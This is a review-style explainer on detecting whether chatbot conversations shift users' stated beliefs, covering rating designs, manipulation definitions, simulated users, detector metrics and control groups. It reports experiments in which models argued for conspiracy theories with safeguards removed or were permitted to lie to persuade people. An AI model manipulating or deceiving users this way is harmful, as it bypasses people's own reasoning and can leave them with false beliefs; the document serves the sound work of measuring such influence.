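# Detecting when a chatbot changes what a user says they believe

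## What counts as a shift in a stated belief

Belief-shift detection means checking whether a person's stated view of a claim changed during a conversation with a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Researchers can use four kinds of evidence: ratings the user gives, the words the user types, the whole transcript, and the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the text. The methods come partly from computer science and partly from social psychology, which has studied how people yield to one another since at least the 1950s. Interest has grown because people now ask chatbots about politics, money, health and work, and because experiments show that the answers can change opinions.

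When a detector flags a conversation, it takes separate evidence to show that the user's statement changed, that the model caused the change, and that the change was bad for the user. A user can talk herself into a decision while the model does little more than prompt her to continue. A model can also cause a change that most people would call a benefit, such as by talking a user out of a false belief.

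### Stated beliefs, private beliefs and shifts

Researchers usually measure belief in a single claim that the user can accept or reject to some degree. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) call this claim a proposition in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, and ask people to rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A stated belief is what the user says about the proposition, or how they rate it, at a given moment. The belief shift is the later stated belief minus the earlier one, and the belief trajectory is the whole series of turn-by-turn ratings.

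A shift in a stated belief may not be a shift in what the person thinks, because people do not always say what they think. The psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished public conformity, a verbal adjustment to the situation, from private acceptance, a more general and lasting change of opinion. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* describes the history of this distinction. In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction between compliance (conforming only in public) and acceptance (conforming in private too), and point out that most measures of conformity do not separate the two. Measures of chatbot influence have the same problem. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1,035 people immediately after a chat, and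 acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a lasting change of mind from a temporary wish to comply.

### An invented example

The following conversation is invented, but its proposition, "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role," is an example Moore and colleagues give of the personal decisions people can bring to their experiment.

The user first types that she has not slept properly since spring but that the pay is good, and she rates the proposition 40. The model then argues for leaving. After its first message, "You are paying for that salary with your sleep," she rates the proposition 60 and replies, "I hadn't counted the sleep as a cost." After the second, "Most people who move to calmer work wish they had gone sooner," she rates it 64 and replies, "Maybe you're right." After the third, "You could manage on a good deal less money," she rates it 58 and replies, "I do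 have a mortgage, though." After the fourth, "Then find the calmer job first and resign afterwards," she rates it 57 and replies, "I'll see what's out there." She rates it 57 again when the chat is over.

Her belief shift is 57 − 40, or +17. Her number rose 20 points after the first message and 4 after the second, then fell by 6 and then by 1. This pattern is realistic. In Moore and colleagues' data, about half of the participants barely changed their beliefs, while the others changed them a good deal early on and then moved partly back.

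The sign of a belief shift can mean different things in different papers. Moore and colleagues have the model argue for the proposition if the user starts at 50 or below, and against it otherwise, and they count movement in the model's direction as positive. For the job user, this gives the same sign as subtracting the starting rating from the final one. A different user who started at 70, heard the case for staying and ended at 53 would have a belief shift of −17 by subtraction and +17 by Moore and colleagues' method.

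### Reinforcement, or moving without changing sides

The job user crossed the midpoint of the scale, from leaning against leaving to leaning slightly towards it, so a detector that counts only changes of side would record her shift. It would miss a user who moved from 60 to 77, also a change of 17 points, because both scores are on the same side of the midpoint. This kind of shift, in which an existing view grows stronger, is called reinforcement.

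In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) define this distinction mathematically. They subtract 50 from every rating, so the sign shows which side the user is on and the size shows how strongly they hold the belief. A belief switch occurs when $x_p \cdot x_i < 0$, where $x_i$ is the initial belief and $x_p$ is the belief after the AI's response. Belief shift is $a \cdot (x_p - x_i)$, where $a$ is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. The job user goes from −10 to +7, and the product is −70, so she switched. The user who went from 60 to 77 goes from +10 to +27 on this scale, and the product is 270, so there was no switch. Both users have a belief shift of +17.

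In one experiment, 304 people rated claims before and after reading a single AI response to each. In 21.0% of cases, the participant switched to the AI's side. In 28.7%, the participant already agreed with the AI and became more certain, and in another 9.0%, the participant still disagreed but became less certain. Nearly two thirds of the shifts towards the AI's position therefore involved no change of side, and a detector that looks only for changes of side would have missed them.

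Those percentages are not rates for real conversations, since each participant saw one short response per claim and no dialogue. Reinforcement is also not bad in itself. Half of the task was fact-checking, where the AI's answers were always correct, and many of the people who grew more confident did so about something true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a worrying case, in which information selected to fit users' hypotheses made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

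In Wu and colleagues' data, 19.3% of responses moved away from the AI's position. Some of these came from participants who had misread which side the AI was on. When the researchers sorted the responses by the stance participants thought the AI had taken, the share fell to 12.2%. Whether a shift counts as "towards the model" can therefore depend on whose reading of the model's message one uses.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

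Influence is the part of a belief shift that the model caused. Measuring it requires knowing what the user would have said without the model's arguments. Suppose the job user would have arrived at 45 by herself after thinking about her sleep for twenty minutes. Then 5 of the 17 points would have occurred anyway, and the model's influence is 12. Researchers can't observe the 45, so they have to estimate it from other people, for instance people in a control conversation, which is a comparable chat where the model does not argue about the tracked proposition. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions about a belief may change the answers, so the measuring itself can contribute to the shift.

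Sources define manipulation differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use persuasion as the broad term for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. They distinguish rational persuasion, which uses facts and reasons that the person can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the person's capacity to reason. Deception is a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises that a manipulated person lacks full awareness or understanding of the influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes both hidden intentions and bypassed scrutiny in its account of manipulation, and notes that manipulation and persuasion overlap.

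Defining manipulation as influence that is hidden or that bypasses the user's reasoning is workable but imprecise. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, shows that each criterion includes some cases that aren't manipulation and misses some that are. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies is manipulating buyers even if they know what the cookies are for, so manipulation need not be hidden. People also accept testimony from a credible source without deliberating about it, but not all testimony is manipulation, so bypassing deliberation is not enough to make influence manipulative. Because the definition requires only one of the two criteria, it keeps the false positives of both.

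Klenk prefers an indifference criterion, under which an influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The criterion can apply to a system with no intentions, because one can ask what function a message serves. However, manipulation may be hard to detect under this criterion because the evidence may not be in the text. For example, the model's second message told the job user that most people who move to calmer work wish they had gone sooner. This is ordinary persuasion if it is true and the model produced it because it bears on her decision, but the same sentence would be manipulation if training for effective influence had favoured such lines whether or not they were true.

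Two studies also provide direct evidence that manipulative wording does not reliably predict belief shift. Shen and colleagues took prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, had GPT-4o apply them to all 1,035 of their conversations, and compared the scores with how far each user's rating had moved. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relation to the size of the shift, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. So even a good classifier of manipulative language should not replace a measure of belief shift, or vice versa.

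### Whether the change was bad

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's own deliberation even if it achieves nothing. Outcome harm occurs only when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour goes against the person's interests. Laws can treat the two differently. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

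Shen and colleagues also separate the question of whether a nudge is manipulation from whether it is wrong. They list circumstances that make the same nudge more serious, including the user's vulnerability and how easily she can reverse the step. Both matter for the job user, because she is short of sleep and resigning is hard to undo. But the conversation ended with advice to find the new job first, and a calmer job may be just what she needs, so the +17 is equally compatible with good and bad advice.

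*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, where new evidence produces the new belief, from drift, where the model's own bias does. The distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply to real conversations than to the partly synthetic dialogues in the paper's tests, because a chatbot often chooses which evidence to give the user. In the job example, the remark about sleep gave the user a real reason to leave, but the model had offered her no reason to stay.

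### What each method gets from the example

The first and last ratings show only that the user moved from 40 to 57. The ratings from each turn also show that she peaked at 64 and that most of the increase came right after the first message, but neither set shows why she moved.

A person or model labelling the user's words doesn't have her ratings. They might label her as doubtful, then interested, then "agrees" at turn two, because she said "Maybe you're right." But her rating rose by only 4 points at that turn, and people say "maybe you're right" for many reasons, including to move on. Going by the ratings, her flat remark about not having counted the sleep as a cost was more telling.

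A predictor that reads the whole transcript can use the model's arguments as well as the user's answers to estimate her final rating. If it guesses 65, it has the direction right but misses the rating by 8 points. A probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), might give a high score for "persuaded" at turn two. That score would describe how the model represents her words, not what she believes. If the model represents politeness as agreement, the probe may well make the same mistake.

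### Measures of how well a detector works

Correlation applies when the detector outputs a number, such as a predicted shift. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means predicted and actual shifts have no linear relation and 1 means they fall exactly on a rising straight line. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict belief shifts, and the models' correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Squaring 0.46 gives about 0.21, so even the best predictions accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation between users. Adding 20 points to every predicted shift would leave the correlation unchanged, so careful papers also report the average error.

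AUROC applies when the detector ranks conversations and each one either contains a real shift or doesn't. It is the chance that a random conversation with a real shift scores higher than a random one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two conversations with a real shift score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.2. The conversation with the shift scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75.

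Acting on the scores requires choosing a threshold, which affects the false-alarm rate, the share of conversations without a shift that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.5 in the same example, the detector flags one of the two unshifted conversations, a false-alarm rate of 50%. Even a 5% rate can produce more false alarms than real finds when shifts are rare. If only 10 conversations in 1,000 contain a shift, the detector wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990 and correctly flags at most 10.

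All of this depends on knowing which conversations contain a shift. If that knowledge comes from people labelling transcripts, someone has to check that the labellers agree. Raw percentages mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If two labellers each mark one turn in ten as a shift but choose different turns, they agree on eight turns out of ten, which is slightly less than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. Myakala and colleagues report a high mean alpha of 0.81, with three labellers for each series of conversations. This shows that the labellers read the dialogues in the same way, but they could all mistake a polite "maybe you're right" for a change of mind.

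## Asking users to rate their belief before, during and after the chat

The most direct way to detect a change in a stated belief is to have the user rate the same proposition before and after talking to the chatbot. Other detectors, such as classifiers that look for belief shifts in transcripts, also depend on these ratings because their output is usually checked against them. A detector that matched the ratings perfectly would also reproduce any inaccuracies caused by users answering politely or carelessly.

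### The signed shift

Moore and colleagues calculate the shift as $(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \cdot s$, where $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{post}}$ are the ratings before and after the conversation, and $s$ is +1 if the model argues for the proposition and −1 if it argues against it. A positive shift therefore means the user moved in the model's direction. The job user started at 40 and ended at 57 while the model argued for leaving, so her signed shift is (57 − 40) · 1 = +17. If she had started at 60, heard the case for staying and ended at 57, her signed shift would be (57 − 60) · (−1) = +3.

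Multiplying by $s$ lets researchers average over people who heard opposite arguments. The job user's rating changed by +17, and the rating of the user who went from 70 to 53 changed by −17. These raw changes average to zero, which looks like no effect, but the signed shifts average to 17.

How researchers choose $s$ also matters. Moore and colleagues base it on the first rating, so that everyone except people who start at exactly 50 hears arguments against their own leaning. This leaves plenty of room on the scale for each person's rating to shift toward the model's position, but the experiment can't detect reinforcement because the model never argues for the view a user already leans toward. The design also makes regression to the mean (the tendency of an unusually high or low rating to be followed by a more ordinary one) look like persuasion.

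### When ratings move in both directions

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used before-and-after ratings, with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Belief started at an average of about 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts was not statistically significant.

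The average changes were similar, but their distributions differed. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Small changes were more common in the second group. An average shift of 13 points can come from many people each finding a theory a little more plausible, or from a smaller number abandoning it, so the distribution is worth reporting alongside the mean.

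The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies with the same design had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups is still good evidence of influence, because participants were randomly assigned and any drift from answering twice should affect both groups equally. But if everyone's rating would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the model raised ratings by 15.6 points in one group and lowered them by 10.1 in the other.

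Participants may have moved their sliders partly to please the chatbot, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by only 4.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory, but still fell by 11.0 points among those who heard the case against it. A wish to please would probably have moved both groups by similar amounts, so the ratings seem to depend at least partly on the model's arguments.

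Ratings can also reverse quickly. One participant rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49 before the conversation and 99 after it. After a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first, the rating dropped to 10. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. The 99 may have been sincere, since the participant heard new arguments before giving the 10, but a researcher who stopped after the first conversation would have recorded the participant as nearly certain of the claim.

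Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. The chatbot had a large positive effect on the posts when it argued against the conspiracies but little effect when it argued for them, even though ratings moved by similar amounts in both directions. People who found a theory more plausible after the chat may have been reluctant to say so in public, or their higher ratings may have overstated what they were willing to endorse. Either way, a detector that reads only what people write could miss shifts that show up in their ratings.

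### A rating after every message

Moore and colleagues built PersuasionTrace, a web platform that records how belief changes between the first and last ratings by asking participants to rate the proposition again after each message from the model. The persuader was GPT-5, which wrote messages of up to 300 characters and was allowed to lie. Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected 255 rounds, each consisting of one conversation and its ratings from a different participant. Most conversations lasted four turns, but participants who discussed a decision of their own could take between two and ten.

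No single result uses all 255 rounds. Participants discussed a personal decision in 106 rounds and a standard debating proposition in 32. In another 24, they discussed a proposition from the same pool by voice. Another 84 people all discussed "Social media are making people stupid" and also rated several related beliefs. The last 9, the control cohort, rated one proposition while talking to the model about an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

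The personal, standard and voice cohorts all moved further in the model's direction than the control cohort, with p-values of about 0.002 or lower, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the control cohort had only nine people, too few to show how much ratings drift when nobody argues about the proposition. If their changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the average change would have a standard error of 5. Moore and colleagues also collected some cohorts at different times and filled them by quota, and they advise caution in comparing them.

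To find typical trajectories among the 84 people who discussed social media, the researchers used k-means, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups by putting each case in the group whose average it most resembles. One group of 44 people had a mean signed shift of 3.9 points on the 100-point scale, and the other, of 40 people, had a mean of 43.7 points. People in the second group moved early, went partly back and then levelled off. The job user followed the same pattern, though her total shift of 17 points is closer to the first group's average.

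Moore and colleagues set k-means to find two groups, and the method always returns the number it is set to find, so the result is not evidence that there are two kinds of people. It would produce a low group and a high group even if people were spread evenly between no movement and a great deal of it. The researchers say that the total amount of movement largely determines the split and that they would need more data to identify subtler differences in shape. Of the 84 people, 54 started at 65 or above, so their ratings had a lot of room to fall when the model argued against the proposition. People with higher starting ratings were also more likely to end up in the high-shift group, as one would expect if room to move or regression to the mean explained part of the result.

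A rating after every message could show which arguments move people. Moore and colleagues' analysis of rhetoric averages the scores for logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility over each conversation and compares them with the total shift, so it doesn't show which arguments moved people. In the 32 standard rounds, appeals to credibility were associated with slightly smaller shifts (p = 0.048). A set of 750 dialogues from an earlier study had an association in the same direction, but Moore and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

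### A simulated user with explicit beliefs

Collecting ratings from people takes time and money, so researchers often have a language model play the user instead. The simplest way is to prompt the model to reply as a participant and report its current belief. Moore and colleagues compared this method with a simulated user that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, which assigns a probability to each statement and specifies how the truth of one statement affects the probability of another.

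The researchers built a separate network for each of 27 propositions. A language model first suggested four beliefs that might explain why people accept or reject the proposition, and how these beliefs affect one another. For the social media proposition, one belief is that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans. A second language model estimated the probability that a randomly selected American would hold each combination of beliefs, and they fitted the network's probabilities to those estimates. The networks are therefore based on language models' predictions about Americans rather than on survey data.

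The simulated user then processes each message in three steps. First, a language model breaks the message into at most five "atoms," each containing one claim or appeal. The model records which beliefs each atom bears on and how relevant the atom is to each belief ($r$, from 0 to 1). It also records how strongly the atom supports or opposes the persuader's case ($p$, from 0 for strongly against to 1 for strongly in favour) and how much the atom relies on logic, emotion or credibility.

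The second step updates the network. The atom's strength is $f = (\phi/3) \cdot r$, where $\phi$ is its rhetorical force, weighted by how susceptible this simulated user is to that kind of appeal. Its direction is $u = 2(p - 0.5)$, which runs from −1 to 1. When $u$ is positive, the simulator multiplies the probability of every network state in which the belief is true by $1 + fu$. When $u$ is negative, it divides by $1 + f|u|$. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

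Suppose a network for the job user contains the belief "My job is ruining my sleep" with a probability of 0.5. The proposition that she should leave has a probability of 0.6 if the belief is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives 0.40 overall and matches her first rating. The model's message about giving up sleep for her salary produces one atom with $\phi = 0.9$, $r = 1$ and $p = 0.9$. Then $f = 0.3$, $u = 0.8$, and the multiplier is 1.24. The probability of the belief about sleep rises from 0.5 to about 0.55, and the probability of the proposition rises from 0.40 to about 0.42. A message with several atoms, or one aimed directly at the proposition, would move the proposition's probability further.

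In the third step, a language model writes the simulated user's reply. It receives the updated probabilities, the conversation so far, the atoms and an instruction not to state any of the numbers.

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each conversation with its belief ratings and score how human the persuaded party seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian simulator averaged 81.3, real people 80.0 and the plain language model 64.7. A language model whose prompt described the network, but which did no updating, averaged 64.2. The paper reports a sample of 50 rounds of each kind, but lists only 32 in the human cohort it names as the source.

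These scores show only that one judge, with one prompt, found the plain language model less convincing as a person, not that the Bayesian simulator changes its beliefs for the reasons people do. Real people scored only 80, slightly below the simulator, so the scale evidently measures resemblance to the judge's idea of a human. The judge also saw the wording and the ratings together, so we can't tell from a single score which of them counted against the plain model. Agreement with human raters would make the scores more credible, though human raters can also judge only what looks plausible.

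Moore and colleagues also tested whether the simulators' final beliefs match people's. They gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real participants and compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.1429 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.1454 for the plain language model, a difference of a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Using one person's result to predict another's gave an error of 0.1507. The judge had put the two simulators almost 17 points apart, but their errors on this test were nearly equal, and the researchers treat even the small difference as a pilot result.

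The plain model did worse in a test of gullibility, in which a "naive" persuader just repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. The plain model moved 0.076 more under this repetition than under GPT-5's arguments, while the Bayesian simulator moved 0.069 less. In a ranking with five frontier models, the naive persuader came second out of six when the target was the plain model and last when it was the Bayesian one. No human participants faced the naive persuader, so the test relies on the assumption that bare repetition wouldn't move them much. If that is right, a detector tested only on plain simulated users could look good at finding shifts that real people wouldn't make.

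### Five categories of change

Wu and colleagues also sort each pair of ratings into one of five categories, because the size of a shift doesn't show whether the user changed sides. In the table below, the AI argues for the claim, and every rating that changes does so by 17 points.

| Category | What happens | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | The user disagreed with the AI and ends on its side | 40 → 57 | 21.0% |
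| Reinforcement | The user agreed with the AI and agrees more strongly | 60 → 77 | 28.7% |
| Weakening | The user disagreed and still does, but less strongly | 20 → 37 | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | The user gives the same rating twice | 40 → 40 | 22.1% |
| Deviation | The user moves away from the AI's side | 40 → 23 | 19.3% |

Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The AI's responses contained either little detail or a lot, and their tone was hedged, neutral or assertive. Participants moved towards the AI's position by an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. People who began with weaker beliefs moved further.

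A study that counted only changes of side would have missed the difference between an assertive tone and a hedged one. Assertive responses shifted beliefs by an average of 13.2 points, compared with 10.6 for hedged responses, but they did not make people more likely to change sides than hedged responses did. Neutral responses shifted beliefs by an average of 15.6 points and also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did.

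Any change in rating counts, however small. A move from 60 to 61 is reinforcement, and "unchanged" requires exactly the same rating on a slider with one-point steps. A participant who agrees with the AI and starts at 100 can't rate her belief any higher, so she will count as unchanged even if the response made her more certain. Wu and colleagues would have reported different shares for the categories if they had treated movements of two or three points as noise.

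Part of the deviation came from users misreading which side the AI was on. This happened in 9.8% of trials, and about three quarters of those trials ended in deviation, compared with 13% of the rest. Many of these users may have been trying to follow the AI. Asking users what they thought the chatbot was arguing takes a few seconds and would help distinguish resistance from misunderstanding.

### Ratings over several weeks

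People often return to the same chatbot, and one conversation can't show whether small shifts in belief add up. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3,080 conversations intended for studying such questions. Each of the 770 participants, all Italian adults, had four conversations a week apart, with the same language model and on the same topic each time (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). They began by writing at least 50 words about their position and then exchanged ten messages with the model. In the first three exchanges, the platform offered them ready-made replies that questioned or challenged what the model had written.

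*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that participants gave after each conversation with a model. They used sliders to rate how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how human the model seemed. They also divided a hypothetical 100 euros between themselves and a charity. People who were highly convinced of their initial arguments mostly stayed that way over four weeks. Their reports of changed opinions varied more and often fell in the upper middle of the scale.

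A participant could report that the conversation had changed her opinion and still be as convinced as ever of her original arguments. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues suggest reading self-reported change as a sense of having been influenced, and warn against treating it as a direct measure of lasting belief change. Self-reports agreed better with the belief ratings in the study by Wu and colleagues. Participants rated the AI's influence on them at an average of 67 out of 100 for factual claims and 55 for opinions, and the measured shifts were also larger for factual claims.

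Talk2AI collects its first conviction rating after the first conversation, so the baseline already includes any change during those ten exchanges, when a shift is perhaps most likely. If people move early and then settle, as the high-shift group in PersuasionTrace did, one would expect four weeks of stable ratings afterwards. Without a rating from before the first chat, it is also impossible to calculate a signed shift from these sliders.

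The title's claim that only susceptible people can be persuaded is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. That evidence is largely an association between personal traits, especially trust in language models, and self-reported opinion change. People who trust these systems may be easier to persuade, but they may also be quicker to say that a conversation influenced them. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the conversations.

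### Whether asking changes the answer

The job user rates the same proposition six times in one short chat, and Moore and colleagues suspect that such repetition may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Someone who has just answered 64 may not want to look fickle by answering 45 a minute later. But seeing a slider after every argument also strongly hints to users that the argument was meant to change their rating. The first effect would make the measured shift too small and the second would make it too large, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone which effect is stronger.

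Researchers could test whether repeated questions affect the ratings by randomly assigning some people to rate their belief after every message and others only at the beginning and end, then comparing the final ratings. PersuasionTrace reports no such comparison, so the repeated questions could be part of the reason its belief ratings level off.

Even with only two ratings, the first can affect the second. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the second slider showed participants where they had put the first. This prevents accidental changes by people who have forgotten their earlier answer, but it also makes it easy to leave the slider where it was. In the experiment, 22.1% of responses didn't change, and that share might have been smaller if participants had had to answer from memory.

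Asking users directly whether they changed their minds avoids the need for a first rating, but it can lead to response substitution, where people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Graham and Coppock's *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021), which Moore and colleagues cite, concerns this problem. Someone asked whether a conversation made her more favourable to leaving her job may just report that she favours leaving. Using a counterfactual question, such as what she would think if the conversation hadn't taken place, reduces this bias. If the job user answered 45, the gap between that and her final 57 would be her own estimate of the model's influence, which is only as reliable as her insight into her own thinking.

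### What sliders and confidence ratings add

A slider from 0 to 100 can register changes that a yes-or-no question would miss, but it is less precise than it looks. In Talk2AI, answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and the median change from one week to the next was about 10 points. Many people seem to use only a few rough positions on the slider, so a change of 3 or 4 points in one user's rating means little, though an average change of 4 points across hundreds of people may be informative.

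A rating of 50, the midpoint, can mean that the user sees good arguments on both sides, has never thought about the question, or wants to get on with the survey. Wu and colleagues removed it to make participants take a side. Someone with no opinion then had to choose something like 49 or 51, and a later move from one to the other would count as a flip. It helps to report the size of the shift as well as whether the user changed sides.

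A single slider also mixes what people think with how sure they are. In Wu and colleagues' study, people rated factual claims by how likely they were to be true, so a rating near 50 meant uncertainty. They rated opinions by how much they agreed, and a person can be certain that she agrees only slightly. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues cite research on resistance to persuasion in which people's certainty varied without a parallel change in attitude. Comparing only attitudes before and after a chat would miss this variation in certainty.

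A separate question would measure changes in confidence. Suppose the job user had also rated her confidence in each answer as 30 before the chat and 80 after. Her 40 would then have been close to a guess and her 57 a fairly settled view, so the 17-point rise would understate the change. If her confidence had instead fallen from 80 to 30, the same rise might mean only that the model had made her less sure of her view.

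## Separating the model's influence from other causes

The rating given by the user in the job example rose by 17 points, but the model's arguments are only one possible reason. She may have given an unusually low rating at the start, or thought the matter through for herself while typing. She may also have moved the slider to be agreeable.

### Drift towards the middle of the scale

Unusually high or low first ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and a simple model shows how large this regression to the mean can be. If two sets of ratings from the same people have the same mean $\mu$, the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the best linear prediction of a person's second rating is

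$$\mu + \rho\,(b_{\text{pre}} - \mu).$$

The predicted change is therefore $-(1-\rho)(b_{\text{pre}} - \mu)$, which grows with the distance between the first rating and the mean.

Regression to the mean can look like persuasion when the persuader always argues against the user's side of the midpoint, as in PersuasionTrace. Suppose the mean rating is 50, the midpoint of the scale, and ratings before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.8. Even if the model influences nobody, people who start at 80 will drift to 74 on average, and people who start at 20 will drift to 26. These raw changes cancel out, but the model argued against the proposition with the first group and for it with the second, so both groups have an average signed shift of 6 points in the model's direction. The artefact is smaller when the mean is elsewhere on the scale, but under these assumptions its average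 is never negative.

Researchers can avoid mistaking drift for the model's influence by choosing the model's side at random, so that drift adds to the signed shift for about as many people as it subtracts from. They can also measure drift with a control conversation. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, needed a control because the model always argued against the person's theory and the analysis covered only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Ratings started at an average of about 81 and fell by 14.6 points among people who heard the counterarguments, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23.1% of the people who heard counterarguments ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

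Regression to the mean was therefore a small part of the effect in that experiment. Other researchers can't assume the same 1.4 points in their own studies, though, because people who rate a belief twice within half an hour may remember their first answer, and ratings taken weeks apart would probably drift further.

### Subtracting the control group's shift

A randomised comparison assigns users by chance to either hear the model's arguments or have a control conversation. If the mean signed shift is 9 points in the treated group and 3 in the control group, the estimated influence is 9 − 3 = 6 points.

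Each user has two possible shifts: $\Delta_i(1)$ if the model argues and $\Delta_i(0)$ if it doesn't. Random assignment makes the treated and control groups alike on average in everything else, including how unusual their first ratings were. The treated group's mean shift therefore estimates the average of $\Delta_i(1)$, and the control group's estimates the average of $\Delta_i(0)$. Subtracting the control mean from the treated mean estimates the average of $\Delta_i(1) - \Delta_i(0)$, which is the effect of the model's arguing.

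The 6-point difference is still an estimate. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 200 people, the standard error of the difference is 2 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 4 and the interval runs from about −2 to 14, so a 6-point difference would be compatible with no influence.

Comparison with a control group can also reveal influence that raw before-and-after ratings understate. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes an experiment with spoken conversations, in which people rated their opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). The raw ratings of the group that heard the case for "too far" changed only modestly, but the group's shift relative to the control group was 0.38 points (p = 0.002) after adjusting for starting opinions.

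People who leave partway can undo the benefit of random assignment. If users who dislike contradiction quit the persuasive chat, those who remain will look easier to persuade than the full group. In the second of Costello and colleagues' two experiments, 5.1% of people in the persuasive chat dropped out, compared with 2.4% in the control. When the researchers counted every dropout as having no change in belief, the estimated effect was still 12.5 points.

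### What the control conversation leaves in

A control group that chats about cats and dogs accounts for the passing of time and for rating the belief twice, but not for the user's own thinking about the topic. In the job example, the user typed about her sleep and her mortgage, and that alone might have changed her rating. Subtracting the control group's change in rating would not remove the effect of this reflection, so it would be counted as the model's influence.

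A stricter control would have the model ask open questions about the job without offering a view. Suppose the mean shift is 9 points with arguments, 5 with open questions and 3 with a conversation about pets. The arguments then account for 4 points, and thinking about the job accounts for another 2. But open questions can still favor one side, as "How is the stress hurting you?" does. If they favor the same side as the arguments, the comparison will underestimate the model's influence.

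Explaining a belief can also change it, because people notice gaps in their reasons. Participants in a study by Costello and colleagues normally described the evidence for their theory before first rating their belief in it. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers had 137 people give the first rating before describing the evidence. Belief fell by 10.3 points in this group and by 10.9 points with the usual order, so the order made little difference.

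Users also bring their own evidence. The job user raised the mortgage herself, just as her rating fell from 64 to 58. If her sister had phoned during the chat with news of a vacancy, the rating might have jumped for a reason that doesn't appear in the transcript. In a randomised experiment, such events should be about equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel out on average. The comparison correctly counts the effect of evidence that a user looks up because of something the model wrote, since she wouldn't have looked otherwise. Determining whether a new belief follows the evidence or the model's bias is a separate task that requires reading the turns.

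Choosing a control is harder when nobody told the model to persuade. A PNAS Nexus study with 1,912 participants examined slant that appears unprompted in historical summaries. People who read such a summary learn about the event and are also exposed to the slant, so comparing them with people who read nothing would mix the effects of the two. A second summary with the same facts and a different emphasis is a better control.

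### Politeness and guesses about the study's purpose

People who rate their belief a second time right after reading a set of arguments may guess what the researchers are looking for, but people who have been chatting about firefighters get no such hint. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, so some of the 6 points in the worked example could come from people trying to please the researchers or be polite to the chatbot.

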